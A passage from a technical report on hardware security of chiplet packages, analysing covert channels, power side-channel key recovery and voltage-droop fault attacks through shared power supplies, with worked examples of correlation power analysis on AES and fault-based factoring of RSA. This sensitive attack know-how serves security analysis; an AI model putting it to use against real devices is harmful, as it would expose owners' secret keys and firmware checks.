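The data rate follows from the length of the readings. If the clock frequency is f and each reading lasts 2^t clock cycles, the rate is

b = f ÷ 2^(t+1)

The extra 1 in the exponent is there because each bit takes two readings. With t = 7, a reading lasts 128 cycles and a bit takes 256, which gives

- 300 MHz ÷ 256 = 1.17 megabits per second on the laboratory board;
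- 200 MHz ÷ 256 = 781 kilobits per second on the Huawei boards;
- 125 MHz ÷ 256 = 488 kilobits per second on the Amazon boards.

The laboratory board is faster in this list only because its clock is faster. The experimenters chose the rate and measured how accurately the channel worked at that rate. A slower rate is not always more accurate, because a longer reading enlarges the difference between the two counts but also gives the voltage and temperature more time to drift between them. On the laboratory board, errors rose to about 1.1% once each reading lasted a tenth of a millisecond or more.

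To send more than one bit at a time, Giechaskiel and colleagues switched on between one and eight of the sender's eight groups, in either the first or the second reading. This gives 16 different symbols, each carrying log₂(16) = 4 bits. The rate is therefore four times 1.17 megabits per second, or about 4.7, though they report 4.6.

Neighbouring levels, such as five groups and six, are harder to tell apart than "on" and "off". The researchers therefore enlarged each group from 500 oscillators to 2,000, for a total of 16,000, and added up the changes in all 25 receiving oscillators. They also set the thresholds between symbols from recorded measurements, so a real receiver would need a calibration phase first. At best, they identified 97.6% of the symbols correctly, and correcting the remaining errors would use up some of the extra speed. They report this test only for the laboratory board,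 so nobody reached the widely quoted 4.6 megabits per second in the Amazon or Huawei cloud.

The 4.6 megabits per second is not a physical limit. Moini and colleagues cite a channel of 8 megabits per second with a TDC as the receiver, although its sender and receiver were on the same FPGA and not explicitly described as being on different dies. However, conditions in the cross-die experiment were favourable. The sender and receiver were synchronised, and no other customer's circuits were running, although the cloud providers' own circuits were. Without synchronisation, the receiver would first have to search for the right timing. Interference is also a concern. In *DoS-FPGA*, Nassar, Machauer and colleagues (2024) sent voltage signals between separate partitions of a data-centre FPGA, but transmission became less reliable as more partitions took part.

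### Signals between separate boards

The coupling extends well beyond the package. In *C3APSULe* (2020), Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer sent signals between FPGAs on separate circuit boards that shared only a power supply unit, which converts mains electricity to 12 volts for a computer. Each board had its own regulator to convert the 12 volts to the 1 volt that the FPGA used.

In one measurement, a sender with 14,000 oscillators lowered the 12-volt supply by about 18 millivolts, or 0.15%. The receiving board's regulator filtered out almost all of this change. Even when the researchers varied the input from 11.5 to 12.5 volts, the ring-oscillator counts on the FPGA stayed about the same.

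To detect the other board's activity despite the voltage regulator, the receiving FPGA repeatedly switched a large load of its own on and off and compared the oscillator counts with and without the load. The load made the FPGA's voltage sag by an amount that depended slightly on the 12-volt input, which was affected by what the other board was doing. In one experiment, this method recovered over 98% of the bits, while the plain oscillator counts gave 53%, hardly better than guessing.

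The researchers tested four boards in every combination of sender and receiver, on two power supply units. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 100%. The channel was very slow, because each bit required hundreds of long readings:

| Sender | Rate to Artix 7 boards (bits per second) | Rate to Kintex 7 boards (bits per second) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | 6.1 | 0.1 | 79–100% |
| CPU | 2.5–6.1 | 0.1–0.8 | 70–97% |
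| GPU | 2.0 | 0.03 | 70–100% |

The rates for CPUs and GPUs are too high in practice because they count only the time spent on readings and leave out the three seconds the researchers waited after starting and after stopping each heavy workload. For FPGA senders, Giechaskiel and colleagues estimate that a 256-bit key would take 0.7 minutes to reach an Artix board and 44.7 minutes to reach a Kintex board, before error correction.

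Even the fastest of these channels was about 190,000 times slower than the simple one-bit channel between dies on the laboratory board. The ratio shows how much weaker the coupling can become when each party has its own regulator and board, but because the chips and methods also differ, it does not measure the effect of the regulators alone. A slow channel can still be enough to send a key, because a key is short and a malicious program that already has it may be able to wait an hour.

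On the GPUs, an ordinary program that loads all the cores was enough to send a signal through two stages of power conversion. Separate regulators may therefore slow this kind of signalling without stopping it when a compute die and a security die draw on the same intermediate supply.

### Why signalling is easier than eavesdropping

The cooperating sender in each of these channels can draw as much current as the hardware allows, hold it for as long as a reading lasts, and repeat anything the receiver misses. But a security die signing a message does none of this. Giechaskiel and colleagues state that their work concerns intentional leakage, although they suggest the same effect could be used for side-channel attacks.

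By a rough estimate, the standard cloud sender changes the supply current 700 times as much as one bit of a key does in the earlier worked example. Moini and colleagues put the power of one similar ring oscillator, on a different FPGA, at about a milliwatt, so the sender's 6,000 oscillators would use 6 watts, or about 7 amperes at 0.85 volts. The key bit changed the security die's current by 10 milliamperes. Averaging reduces random noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so an attacker would need 700², or about 500,000, readings to detect that bit as clearly as the receiver detected one bit from the sender.

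The real number could be much higher or lower. A key-dependent current may last only a few nanoseconds, and a ring oscillator that averages over a microsecond would dilute it a hundredfold or more. A TDC avoids most of this dilution, and an attacker trying to recover a key does not need 99.9% certainty from each comparison. Designers can build encryption circuits whose power use depends less on the key. The calculation mainly shows why a drop from amperes to milliamperes makes the attack take far more than several hundred times as long.

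Eavesdropping also requires more knowledge than covert communication, where the receiver knows in advance what a 0 and a 1 look like. An attacker looking for a key has to work out when the secret operation takes place, line up many recordings of it, and predict how each possible key would affect the current. Most of the victim's current is unrelated to the key and adds to the noise in the recordings.

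The physical path is still the same in both cases, and a smaller current moves the voltage by a proportionally smaller amount. Whether an attacker can extract a key-dependent signal from the noise with a realistic number of recordings depends on the victim's circuit and can't be inferred from a data rate in megabits per second.

The direction of the signal also matters. In these experiments, the sender was a large load and the receiver was a small, quiet circuit. A security die monitoring a compute die, for instance to check it for tampering as Monfared and colleagues propose, is in much the same position as that receiver. A compute die monitoring a security die has to pick out the signal from its own noise, as in the earlier worked example. An attacker may be able to idle most of the compute die during the measurement, which would remove much of that noise but would not strengthen the security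 die's signal.

Showing that one die can eavesdrop on another, and not just receive signals from it, requires an experiment on a victim that does not cooperate. Di Natale and colleagues reviewed the research on chiplet security in 2026 and found threat analyses, covert channels and probing attacks, but no explicit demonstration of one chiplet spying on another in the same package.

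## Can a neighbouring die recover a secret key?

Recovering a key means eavesdropping on a victim that does not cooperate. Researchers have done this through the power supply within one die and between separate chips on one board. It is less clear whether anyone has done it between two dies in one package.

### Guessing a key one byte at a time

The usual target in these experiments is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects most encrypted disks and network connections. Its 128-bit version encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a 16-byte key. Nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, but AES begins by handling each byte separately. It combines a data byte x with a key byte k by XOR, which flips the bits of x wherever k has a 1. It then looks up the result in a fixed, public table called the *S-box*. An attacker can therefore test one key byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values,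 so the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

*Correlation power analysis* tests these guesses as follows:

1. The attacker records a trace, the series of sensor readings during one operation, for each of many encryptions whose data they know.
2. They guess a value for k and calculate the S-box output for every encryption.
3. They predict the power use of each encryption, usually by counting the 1s in the output. This count is the *Hamming weight*, and circuits often draw more current when it is higher.
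4. They calculate how well the predictions correlate with the recorded readings at each moment in the traces.
5. They repeat this for all 256 values of k and keep the one with the strongest correlation.

Suppose the data bytes in three encryptions are 8, 9 and 12. If the key byte is 0, the S-box outputs contain 2, 1 and 7 ones. If it is 5, they contain 6, 7 and 1. If the victim draws far more current in the third encryption than in the other two, its key byte is probably not 5. But a key byte of 1 gives 1, 2 and 6 ones, which fits almost as well as 0. More encryptions will separate the two, because the S-box scrambles its input so thoroughly that the counts for a wrong key byte cannot keep matching the current.

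An attacker who sees only the encrypted output can work backwards from the last step of AES. Most of the FPGA attacks below do this, so they don't need to know or control the original data.

### How many traces an attack needs

The number of traces depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the correct predictions and the recordings. A standard approximation is

N ≈ 28 ÷ ρ²

The formula follows from how much a measured correlation varies by chance. With N traces, each measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so the difference between the correlations for the correct guess and a wrong guess has a standard deviation of about √(2/N). If the true correlation is ρ for the correct guess and zero for the wrong one, the difference averages ρ. For the correct guess to have the higher measured correlation 99.99% of the time, ρ must be at least 3.72 times the standard deviation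 of the difference. This requires at least N = 2 × 3.72² ÷ ρ² traces, or about 28 ÷ ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 280,000 |
| 0.001 | 28 million |

When the signal is weak, ρ is roughly the size of the variation the attacker can predict divided by the size of all other variation in the readings. If the transfer impedance between two dies halves and the noise stays the same, ρ also halves, and the attacker needs four times as many traces.

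The formula assumes that the noise is random and independent between traces, that the traces line up in time, and that the attacker knows which moment to examine. It also compares the correct value with only one wrong value. Recovering a full AES key means ruling out 16 × 255 = 4,080 wrong values, so even at 99.99% per comparison the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as about 40%. But an attacker doesn't need to get every byte right at once, because they can try the second- and third-best values of the doubtful bytes. The formula is good for estimating the scale of an attack, but its result can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

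### Attacks within one die

In *FPGA-Based Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks*, Zhao and Suh (2018) built a power monitor from ring oscillators on an FPGA and used it to attack a circuit running RSA, a method for encryption and digital signatures. Later work has concentrated on AES and on more sensitive sensors. *RDS* (Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović, 2023) measures delays in the FPGA's wiring rather than in its logic gates. *LeakyDSP* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues) uses the FPGA's built-in blocks for multiplication and addition, which existing checks for malicious circuits tend to overlook. *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?* (Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues) tests a time-to-digital converter (TDC) in Amazon's cloud rather than in the laboratory.

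| Study and sensor | Chip | Traces for the whole AES key |
|---|---|---|
| Spielmann and colleagues, wiring delay | Single-die FPGA on a research board | 16,000–91,000 |
| Spielmann and colleagues, TDC | Same | 23,000–95,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, arithmetic blocks | Small single-die FPGA | 25,000–58,000 |
| Glamočanin and colleagues, TDC | Large FPGA in Amazon's cloud | 500,000 |

The ranges in the first three rows come from moving the sensor or the victim around the chip. With the AES circuit in one corner, Spielmann and colleagues needed an average of about 26,000 traces from the neighbouring region and 67,000 from the farthest region they tested, so distance within a die slows the attack but does not prevent it.

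A faster victim circuit can also be harder to attack. The AES circuits in the first three rows ran at only 20 megahertz. When Zhang and colleagues raised the clock to 100 megahertz, the attack from their best sensor position needed 78,000 traces instead of 25,000. Temperature changes can also make the key harder to recover. When Spielmann and colleagues heated a small FPGA by about 37 °C while recording, 70,000 traces were no longer enough to recover the full key, although they still ruled out most of the possibilities.

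The attack in Amazon's cloud was harder because the chip is much larger. The sensor could produce 160 readings, but only five values appeared in all the traces. Glamočanin and colleagues could see the ten rounds of AES after averaging a hundred traces. Their first attack recovered the whole key from 500,000 traces. They then repeated the experiment 30 times and recovered the whole key in 42% of the attempts. They restarted the cloud machine each time, which may have given them a different chip. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.0075 for 500,000 traces, and the correlations they plotted for one key byte are of the same order of magnitude.

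### Attacks between chips on one board

In 2018, Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues showed in *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* that the sensor and the victim don't have to be in the same package. They used a side-channel research board with two separate FPGAs. One ran AES or RSA, and the other contained the sensor, a TDC. *Remote Attacks on FPGA Hardware* (Gnad, 2020) describes how they modified the board. They added a bridge so that both chips drew their core voltage from the same supply, which Gnad considers typical of commercial boards. In one version they also removed all the small capacitors near the FPGAs.

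The correct value of an AES key byte stood out after about 20,000 traces without those capacitors and after about 2.5 million with them. Collecting 2.5 million traces requires only about 40 megabytes of encrypted data, which many devices process in seconds.

The same group's best attack within a single chip needed about one-fortieth of the 20,000 traces, or about 500. The TDC in the single-chip experiment reached a correlation of about 0.2, for which the formula gives 700 traces, fairly close to 500.

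The capacitors raised the number of traces needed 125-fold, which by the same formula means they weakened the signal relative to the noise by a factor of roughly 11. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of a two-FPGA board, described earlier, removing the capacitors increased the disturbance from one chip to the other nearly 40-fold. The two figures may differ because removing capacitors lets in more noise as well as more signal.

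The attack on RSA needed only one recording, made with all the capacitors in place. RSA works through its secret key bit by bit. In this circuit, each step included one multiplication, and a second ran only if the key bit was 1. Each step lasted 224 clock cycles, or about 9 microseconds. The voltage dipped when the second multiplier switched on, overshot when it switched off, and stayed level otherwise. Gnad could read the key bits from this pattern.

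AES leaks in bursts of a few nanoseconds, which small capacitors smooth out well, but they have more trouble absorbing a change that lasts microseconds. The RSA key had only 224 bits, far too few for real use, because the victim FPGA had no room for more. Gnad points out that a longer key would make the attack easier because each step would last longer. Limiting how often a security die uses its key does not protect the key if a single use reveals it.

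A separate voltage regulator may not protect the key. In *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability*, Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra attacked AES software on ordinary microcontrollers, which are small processors for embedded devices. When they connected an oscilloscope directly to the power input of one device, they recovered the full key from 1,000 traces, each the average of ten recordings. They then measured the output of a 3.3-volt regulator on a different board that shared only the power source with the victim, and still recovered the full key from 12,000 averaged traces.

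An oscilloscope made the measurements, so this was not an attack by one chip on another. The experiment shows that a key-dependent signal can pass through a regulator, but not that a sensor built from logic gates could detect it there. The victim also ran AES in software, where each step takes many clock cycles. The resulting slow changes in power draw probably pass through a regulator more easily than the short bursts from a dedicated AES circuit.

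In another experiment, Sanjaya and colleagues recovered bytes of the key without a probe. They placed the victim's board and a Bluetooth transmitter board half a metre apart and connected both to the same power supply. The victim's activity affected the transmitter's radio signal, which they picked up with a receiver 10 centimetres from the transmitter. A chip with a radio can thus broadcast information about its neighbour's power use without containing a sensor or malicious code.

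### Has anyone done it between dies in one package?

Two of the studies above used large FPGAs with several dies. They are evidence that key recovery works within such a chip, but not that it works across its dies, because neither study claims that a boundary between dies separated the sensor from the victim. Glamočanin and colleagues used Amazon's machines, which contain the same three-die FPGA that Giechaskiel and colleagues used for their covert channel, but they separated the AES circuit from the sensor by only one column of unused arithmetic blocks. Spielmann and colleagues also ran their attack on AMD's Alveo U200, a data-centre card with a three-die FPGA, and placed the sensor close to the victim to represent the victim's worst case.

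Published papers seem to disagree about whether anyone has gone further. Di Natale and colleagues found no demonstration with a chiplet as the observer, but Monfared and colleagues write that earlier attacks have already used power leakage to obtain information from a neighbouring chiplet. They cite no experiment that recovered a key this way. The work they mention next monitors neighbouring chiplets for anomalies, and their reference list also includes Giechaskiel and colleagues' covert channel and a method for identifying cloud FPGAs by their power networks. Later in the same discussion, they say their own sensing technique might make attacks on neighbouring chiplets possible.

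The two accounts are compatible if "information" includes deliberate messages and clues about which circuit a neighbour is running, both of which are much easier to obtain than a key. None of the key-recovery experiments described here used the power delivery network to attack one die from another in the same package, although such an experiment may exist.

The experiment would be fairly easy to set up, since researchers already have sensors and AES circuits that run on multi-die FPGAs and would only have to place them on different dies. The lack of a published result is therefore weak evidence that the attack fails. The board-level experiments are stronger evidence that it could succeed, because dies that share a rail inside a package are usually more closely connected electrically than chips that share only a board.

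The Amazon result gives a rough idea of the effort. Within one region of that FPGA, the attack took 500,000 traces. If a sensor on the next die received half the signal with the same noise, the attack would need 2 million traces, and with a tenth of the signal it would need 50 million. None of these studies measured what fraction reaches the next die, and Giechaskiel and colleagues did not compare the strength of their signal there with its strength on the sender's own die.

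### The Grenoble simulation

The closest published work to an attack between chiplets is the study by Di Natale and colleagues mentioned earlier. They did all their validation in simulation, although they call it experimental. The study also concerns electromagnetic pickup, not a shared power supply.

They first simulated a reference case in which the attacker has direct access to the victim's supply current. The victim was a very small circuit in an old 130-nanometre manufacturing process. It performs one 8-bit step of AES, combining a data byte with a key byte and looking up the result in the S-box. They ran it once for each of the 256 possible data bytes and recorded its supply current. An attack on these traces clearly identified the key byte.

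Next they modelled how that current would affect a second chiplet lying face down above the first, with an air gap of 20 micrometres. The victim's power line was a metal strip 1 millimetre long. On the second chiplet they placed either a small square metal plate or another strip parallel to the power line. They calculated the current the victim's activity would induce in each, then repeated the attack.

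Both versions revealed the key byte, but their signals looked different from the original. The plate responded to how fast the supply current was changing, not to its level, so the ordinary attack did not easily find the key. Di Natale and colleagues had to add up the readings over time to approximate the original trace. The parallel strip distorted the signal in a more complicated way, and the key byte was visible only at the end, when the S-box output changed. An attacker on a neighbouring die may therefore need to understand the path between the dies as well as the victim. Supply coupling can cause similar distortion, such as the dips and overshoots in the board-level RSA attack.

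The small number of traces does not indicate how many a real attack would need. A complete AES circuit may process 16 bytes at once, and the activity of the other 15 acts as noise when the attacker examines one byte. If all 16 contribute equally, the best possible correlation is 1/√16 = 0.25, and the formula gives about 450 traces. The larger problem is that the simulation omitted the capacitors of a real power supply, as noted earlier, and had no other active circuits. Di Natale and colleagues also acknowledge that the shape and position of their pickup structures are unrealistic.

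### Noise from the compute die

A sensor on a busy compute die would pick up much more noise than any sensor in these experiments. In the earlier worked example, one bit of the key changed the security die's current by 10 milliamperes, or 5 milliamperes either side of the average. Suppose the compute die draws 875 amperes and its current fluctuates randomly by about 5 amperes, less than 1%. An ampere of the compute die's current changes the voltage at the sensor at least as much as an ampere of the security die's current, so the correlation is at most about 0.001 and the attack needs at least 28 million traces.

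If the attacker idles the compute die and the fluctuation falls to 50 milliamperes, the correlation could rise to 0.1, and an ideal sensor would need only 2,800 traces. A real sensor would then become the main limit. A TDC with steps of 0.3 millivolts has a typical rounding error of about 0.09 millivolts, while the key bit moves the voltage by only half a microvolt either side of its average in the resistive part of the example. Rounding alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.006 and raise the number of traces back to roughly 800,000. The supplier of a malicious die could improve on this with many sensors or a better one, but someone who only rents the compute die could not.

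These numbers depend entirely on the assumed currents, but they show that an attacker gains a great deal by quieting the compute die, and that the attack could be feasible for one attacker and infeasible for another in the same package.

### Finding the right moment

All the FPGA experiments above gave the attacker a signal at the start of each encryption. Glamočanin and colleagues took it from the AES circuit, for example, and Gnad and colleagues sent it from one chip to the other. In a real attack, the attacker would have to detect when the secret operation begins without such a signal.

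Lining up the traces is easy if the victim's operation stands out in each one. In Gnad's single-chip experiment, the first round of AES caused a large drop in the sensor readings, which could serve as a starting point for alignment. Alignment is much harder when the operation is invisible in a single trace. On the Amazon FPGA, Glamočanin and colleagues showed the AES rounds in an average of a hundred traces, but averaging works only if the traces are already aligned.

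Poor timing greatly increases the number of traces an attack needs, because that number grows with the inverse square of the correlation. If the key-dependent moment falls at random among ten readings, the correlation at any one of them drops to about a tenth, and the attack needs about 100 times as many traces. Adding up all ten readings reduces this to about ten times as many, since the sum contains the whole signal but also the noise of ten readings. An attacker whose own program requests each signature knows roughly when the work starts, but a security die that waits for a random time before starting would reduce this advantage.

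### How often the victim uses the key

An attacker can collect a million traces quickly when a circuit encrypts a stream of data. If a security die used one AES key to encrypt its traffic with the compute die, 28 million blocks would be only about 450 megabytes of data. A sensor might not record every block at that speed, but the attacker would still have plenty of encryptions to measure.

Collecting enough traces can take much longer when the die signs messages instead of encrypting data. At one signature per second, 500,000 traces take about six days and 28 million take almost eleven months. At one per minute, they take about a year and 53 years. The same leak can therefore be serious for a die that encrypts constantly but almost irrelevant for one that signs a licence once a day, unless a single signature reveals the key, as it did in the RSA experiment. A die that only checks firmware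 signatures may not hold a secret key, because checking requires only the public key.

### Protected cryptography

Gnad says the AES circuit in the board-level attack had no protection against side channels. He considers this realistic because designers who expect only remote attackers often omit it. The other FPGA studies mostly attacked a freely available AES circuit and also report no countermeasures.

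A well-designed security die should be a harder target. The RSA attack worked because the circuit did extra work only when a key bit was 1. An implementation that performs the same operations for either bit value would remove that pattern, although smaller data-dependent differences could remain. For AES, designers can use masking, which mixes the secret values with fresh random numbers so that the simple predictions in correlation power analysis no longer match the current. The trace counts in this section do not apply to circuits protected in these ways, but they do apply to the many chips whose designers assumed that nobody could measure the supply without opening the case.

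## Can one die cause errors in another?

Reading a neighbouring die's key through the power supply requires detecting microvolt signals in noise. Causing an error requires a voltage droop of tens or hundreds of millivolts, but the difference in size between the dies now helps the attacker. The droop needed depends mainly on the timing margin of the security die's circuits.

### How a droop becomes a wrong value

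A digital circuit works in step with a clock. At each tick, small memory cells called *registers* store whatever values have reached their inputs. Between ticks, signals travel from one register through a chain of logic gates to the next, and the slowest signal has to arrive before the following tick. Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori, in *FPGAhammer*, a 2018 study of voltage attacks inside FPGAs, give a condition equivalent to

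T > t_reg + t_logic + t_setup − t_skew

Here T is the clock period, t_reg is the time the first register takes to output its value, and t_logic is the delay of the longest path through the gates. The result must hold steady for t_setup before the tick, and t_skew allows for the clock reaching the two registers at slightly different moments. A droop slows the gates, which increases the delays on the right. If their sum exceeds T, the second register may store an old or half-finished value, which is a *timing fault*.

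Suppose a clock runs at 1 gigahertz, so T is 1,000 picoseconds. The register takes 50 picoseconds, the logic 820 and the setup 30, and there is no skew. The total is 900 picoseconds, which leaves a margin, or *slack*, of 100. If a droop slows everything by 5%, the total rises to 945 picoseconds and the result is still correct. At 12%, the total rises to 1,008 and the result arrives 8 picoseconds late. On the boards that Moini and colleagues calibrated, a drop of a few tens of millivolts slowed the gates by about 10%, so this circuit could withstand a drop of roughly that size.

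A slow path can cause an error only when the data being processed send a signal along it. Adding 1 to the binary number 0111 carries from the last digit all the way to the first, whereas adding 1 to 0100 changes only the last digit. The same voltage droop can therefore cause an error in one calculation but not in the next.

Real circuits often have more margin than their designers count on, because timing software assumes slow silicon and high temperatures. Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2020), in *Power Distribution Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, tested 1,024 random combinations of victim position, path length and attacker size on the single-die Cyclone V described earlier. Paths with zero slack in the software's analysis typically still worked when the supply was 140 millivolts (13%) below its nominal 1.1 volts.

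Once the margin runs out, errors become common very quickly. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of GPUs running below their normal voltage, approximates the chance of a fault as

P ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

where V is the supply voltage, V_min the lowest safe voltage and β a constant. Each further millivolt of droop multiplies the chance by the same factor. Krautter and colleagues saw a similarly sharp threshold when they varied the clock of an AES circuit under attack. At 142 megahertz they could not cause a single fault, but between 145 and 151 megahertz the fault rate climbed steeply.

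### Crashes, random errors and useful errors

A deep enough droop can crash the victim, cause an error the attacker can't exploit, or cause an error that gives the attacker a key or gets them past a check.

Crashes are the easiest errors to produce. In *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, Gerber attacked a neural-network accelerator on an FPGA and crashed the whole system, which then needed a power cycle, but did not manage to change the network's outputs as intended. Crashing a security die leaks no key, so it helps an attacker only if the rest of the package keeps working without that die.

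Random errors matter more to some victims than to others. *Faults That Fortify* reports that low-voltage faults in GPU workloads appear mainly as small arithmetic errors, which a neural network can often tolerate. In a security die, a random error might produce an invalid signature.

An attacker usually needs a droop within a narrow range of strength to cause a useful error. Provelengios and colleagues attacked a circuit performing RSA 50 times at each attacker size and recorded whether each attempt had no effect, revealed the key or reset the board. The chance of obtaining the key was highest just below the size at which the board usually reset.

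The victim's algorithm also determines which errors are useful to an attacker. An attack on AES needs an error at a particular stage of the encryption. An attack on a common way of computing RSA can use almost any error in one half of the calculation.

### From a faulty output to a key

*Differential fault analysis* compares the correct result of an encryption with a faulty result for the same data. The attacker requests the encryption twice and disturbs it once. The attacker doesn't need to know the data, only that the data are the same both times.

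Krautter and colleagues aimed to cause an error in a single byte just before the ninth of AES's ten rounds. The ninth round mixes that byte with three others, so the error spreads to four bytes. The tenth round doesn't mix bytes, so exactly four bytes of the output are wrong, in known positions. The attacker can also tell from this pattern that the fault came at the right time.

The four wrong bytes depend on four bytes of the key used in the last round, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. For each value, the attacker undoes the last round on both outputs and compares the results. The original error was in one of four bytes and could have changed it in 255 ways, so only 4 × 255 = 1,020 differences are possible. A wrong guess gives an essentially random difference, which matches one of those 1,020 about once in 4.2 million guesses. One pair of outputs therefore leaves about a thousand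 candidates, and a second pair usually leaves only the correct one. Eight pairs are enough to find all 16 bytes of the last-round key, and the attacker can calculate the original key from those bytes.

Correlation power analysis, by contrast, took thousands to millions of recordings in the previous section's experiments. But differential fault analysis fails if the die never encrypts the same block twice, for instance because it mixes a fresh random number into each block. Krautter and colleagues note that other methods need only faulty outputs, though they had not tested whether droops inside an FPGA were precise enough for those methods.

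RSA can be even more fragile. Its public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds p or q can calculate the private key. To save time, many implementations calculate a signature separately for p and for q and then combine the two halves. Suppose, using much smaller numbers than real keys do, that p is 5, q is 11 and N is 55, and that anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 55. The correct signature on the message 7 is 28, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7.

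Now a droop corrupts the half of the calculation for p, and the signature comes out as 39. Dividing 39 cubed by 55 leaves a remainder of 29, which differs from the message by 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 55 is 11, which is the secret prime q. The difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 5 because only the half for p was wrong.

Provelengios and colleagues obtained private keys from single faulty outputs in this way. They did not have to time the droop to a particular step, since the calculation took between 0.59 and 14.7 milliseconds on average, depending on key length. Their longest key had only 512 bits, much too short for real use, but the method does not depend on the length. A security die can block the attack by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it, unless the attacker can also disturb the check.

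### One wrong comparison

A fault can compromise even a security die that only checks firmware. However strong the signature scheme, the check ends in a single result, match or no match. If a fault changes that result or makes the processor skip the instruction that acts on it, the die loads firmware it should have refused, as in MITRE's example earlier.

In *FPGA Needle*, Gross, Krautter and colleagues (2023) found signs of this kind of fault. They ran a program that added 1 to a number 500 times in a row while nearby FPGA logic disturbed the supply voltage, and collected 1,000 wrong answers on one of their boards. In 613 cases the answer was below 500, as if the processor had skipped some additions. In 23 cases it was slightly above 500, as if the processor had repeated some. They did not attack a firmware check, but they cite earlier work in which skipped instructions gave an attacker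 higher privileges on the same type of processor core.

The attacker has to hit one instruction among many, but can usually try again at every start-up and needs to succeed only once. *SoK* puts the success rate of voltage and clock glitching with laboratory equipment at about 1.4%. If each attempt has that chance, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A droop from a neighbouring die would probably be less precise, and crashes would slow the attacker down, but they can keep trying if the security die allows unlimited restarts.

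### Faults within one chip

Researchers have used the shared power supply to cause faults in encryption circuits, ordinary processors and FPGA configurations. Besides the two studies by Krautter, Gross and their colleagues, there are two main examples. In *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (2022), Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues used FPGA logic to disturb a processor. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) deals with faults in FPGA configurations that are still loading.

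| Study | Device and shared supply | Outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krautter and colleagues | Intel Cyclone V; one supply for attacker and victim logic | Recovered AES keys | 88–96% of 5,000 keys, depending on the board |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Zynq UltraScale+; one 0.85-volt source for FPGA logic and processors | Wrong multiplications, corrupted AES data and crashes, but no key | No rate per attempt |
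| Gross and colleagues | Pynq-Z1 and DE1-SoC boards; FPGA logic and processor share a power network | Skipped instructions and AES errors that can reveal a key | About 10% of AES faults were usable |
| *Hacking the Fabric* | Pynq-Z1 board; shared supply | Corrupted configuration | One of three test designs affected, with the checksum off; no rate per attempt |

The attack by Krautter and colleagues is the most complete. The victim was an unprotected AES circuit that met its timing limits even under worst-case assumptions, and the boards used their normal power supplies. The attacker's circuits filled roughly 35 to 45% of the chip's logic. Recovering a key took about 18,000 encryption requests and 2.3 seconds on average, because only about one request in 800 produced a usable fault. If a security die answered one request per second, the attack would take five hours. Most of the failures came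 from droops that changed several bytes at once. Three boards of the same model differed noticeably in how easily they failed.

Attacking a processor proved harder. Mahmoud and colleagues filled 86% of the FPGA's logic with power-wasting circuits and pulled the processor's supply down from 0.85 to 0.68 volts, a drop of 20%. The processor's rated maximum is 1.5 gigahertz, and without the attack it worked correctly up to about 1.9. With the attack, multiplications gave wrong results from 1.59 gigahertz upwards. That is still about 6% above the rated maximum, so the attack works only if the processor is already running above that maximum or the attacker can raise the processor's clock.

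AES software on the same processor failed at only two neighbouring clock settings, 15 megahertz apart. At higher settings the processor stopped responding. The errors corrupted the copying of data into and out of the encryption, not the encryption itself, so they revealed nothing about the key.

Gross and colleagues then produced usable AES faults with FPGA logic alone. The errors arose while the processor was loading lookup tables from memory into its cache, and they disappeared if the tables were already there. The program ran without an operating system. Under Linux, crashing was a serious obstacle, and the group had not found settings that caused enough useful faults without crashes.

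The attacking logic does not have to look malicious. Gross and colleagues built theirs from the rounds of a cipher. *Secure sharing of FPGAs in the Cloud* (Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori, 2021) cites a precise attack on AES that used seemingly harmless circuits.

The configuration attack instead targets the loading of the file that determines an FPGA's circuits. A droop during loading can change the circuits themselves, not just one result. In *Hacking the Fabric*, this affected one of three test designs when the checksum on the file was off. With the checksum on, the chip did not load the damaged file. *FLARE* (2025) extends the idea to the address at which a configuration is loaded, so that a new circuit could overwrite another user's. A security die that reads its rules or firmware from memory at start-up faces a comparable risk, and needs to check what it has stored as well as the file it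 received.

### From one die to the next

In all of these experiments, the source of the fault and its target were on the same die. In the Cyclone V and the Zynq chips, the FPGA logic and the processor are on one piece of silicon. No published experiment appears to show one die causing a fault in another die in the same package through the power supply, although one may exist.

Several results make it plausible that one die can cause errors in another. All the dies in an AMD UltraScale+ FPGA run their logic from one nominal supply, and Giechaskiel and colleagues showed that activity on one die slows the gates on the next. On a larger Intel FPGA, the Arria 10, Provelengios and colleagues caused faults at every distance they tested, in paths that met their timing limits. As on the Cyclone V, an inductor on the board caused part of the voltage drop, here 38 millivolts, and such a drop would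 reach every die powered through that inductor.

But a signal between dies is far weaker than a fault requires. In the covert channel on Amazon's boards, the sender lowered the receiver's count of about 1,065 by only a few. A drop of three would mean a slowdown of about 0.3%, while the circuit in the example above fails at 11%. If the slowdown is proportional to the sender's current, that current would have to grow about 40-fold to cause a fault, from roughly 7 to 280 amperes. Avnet's reference converter for similar FPGAs supplies a third of that. The attacker may need less current than this estimate, because each reading averaged the voltage over about a microsecond and could have hidden a short, deeper dip.

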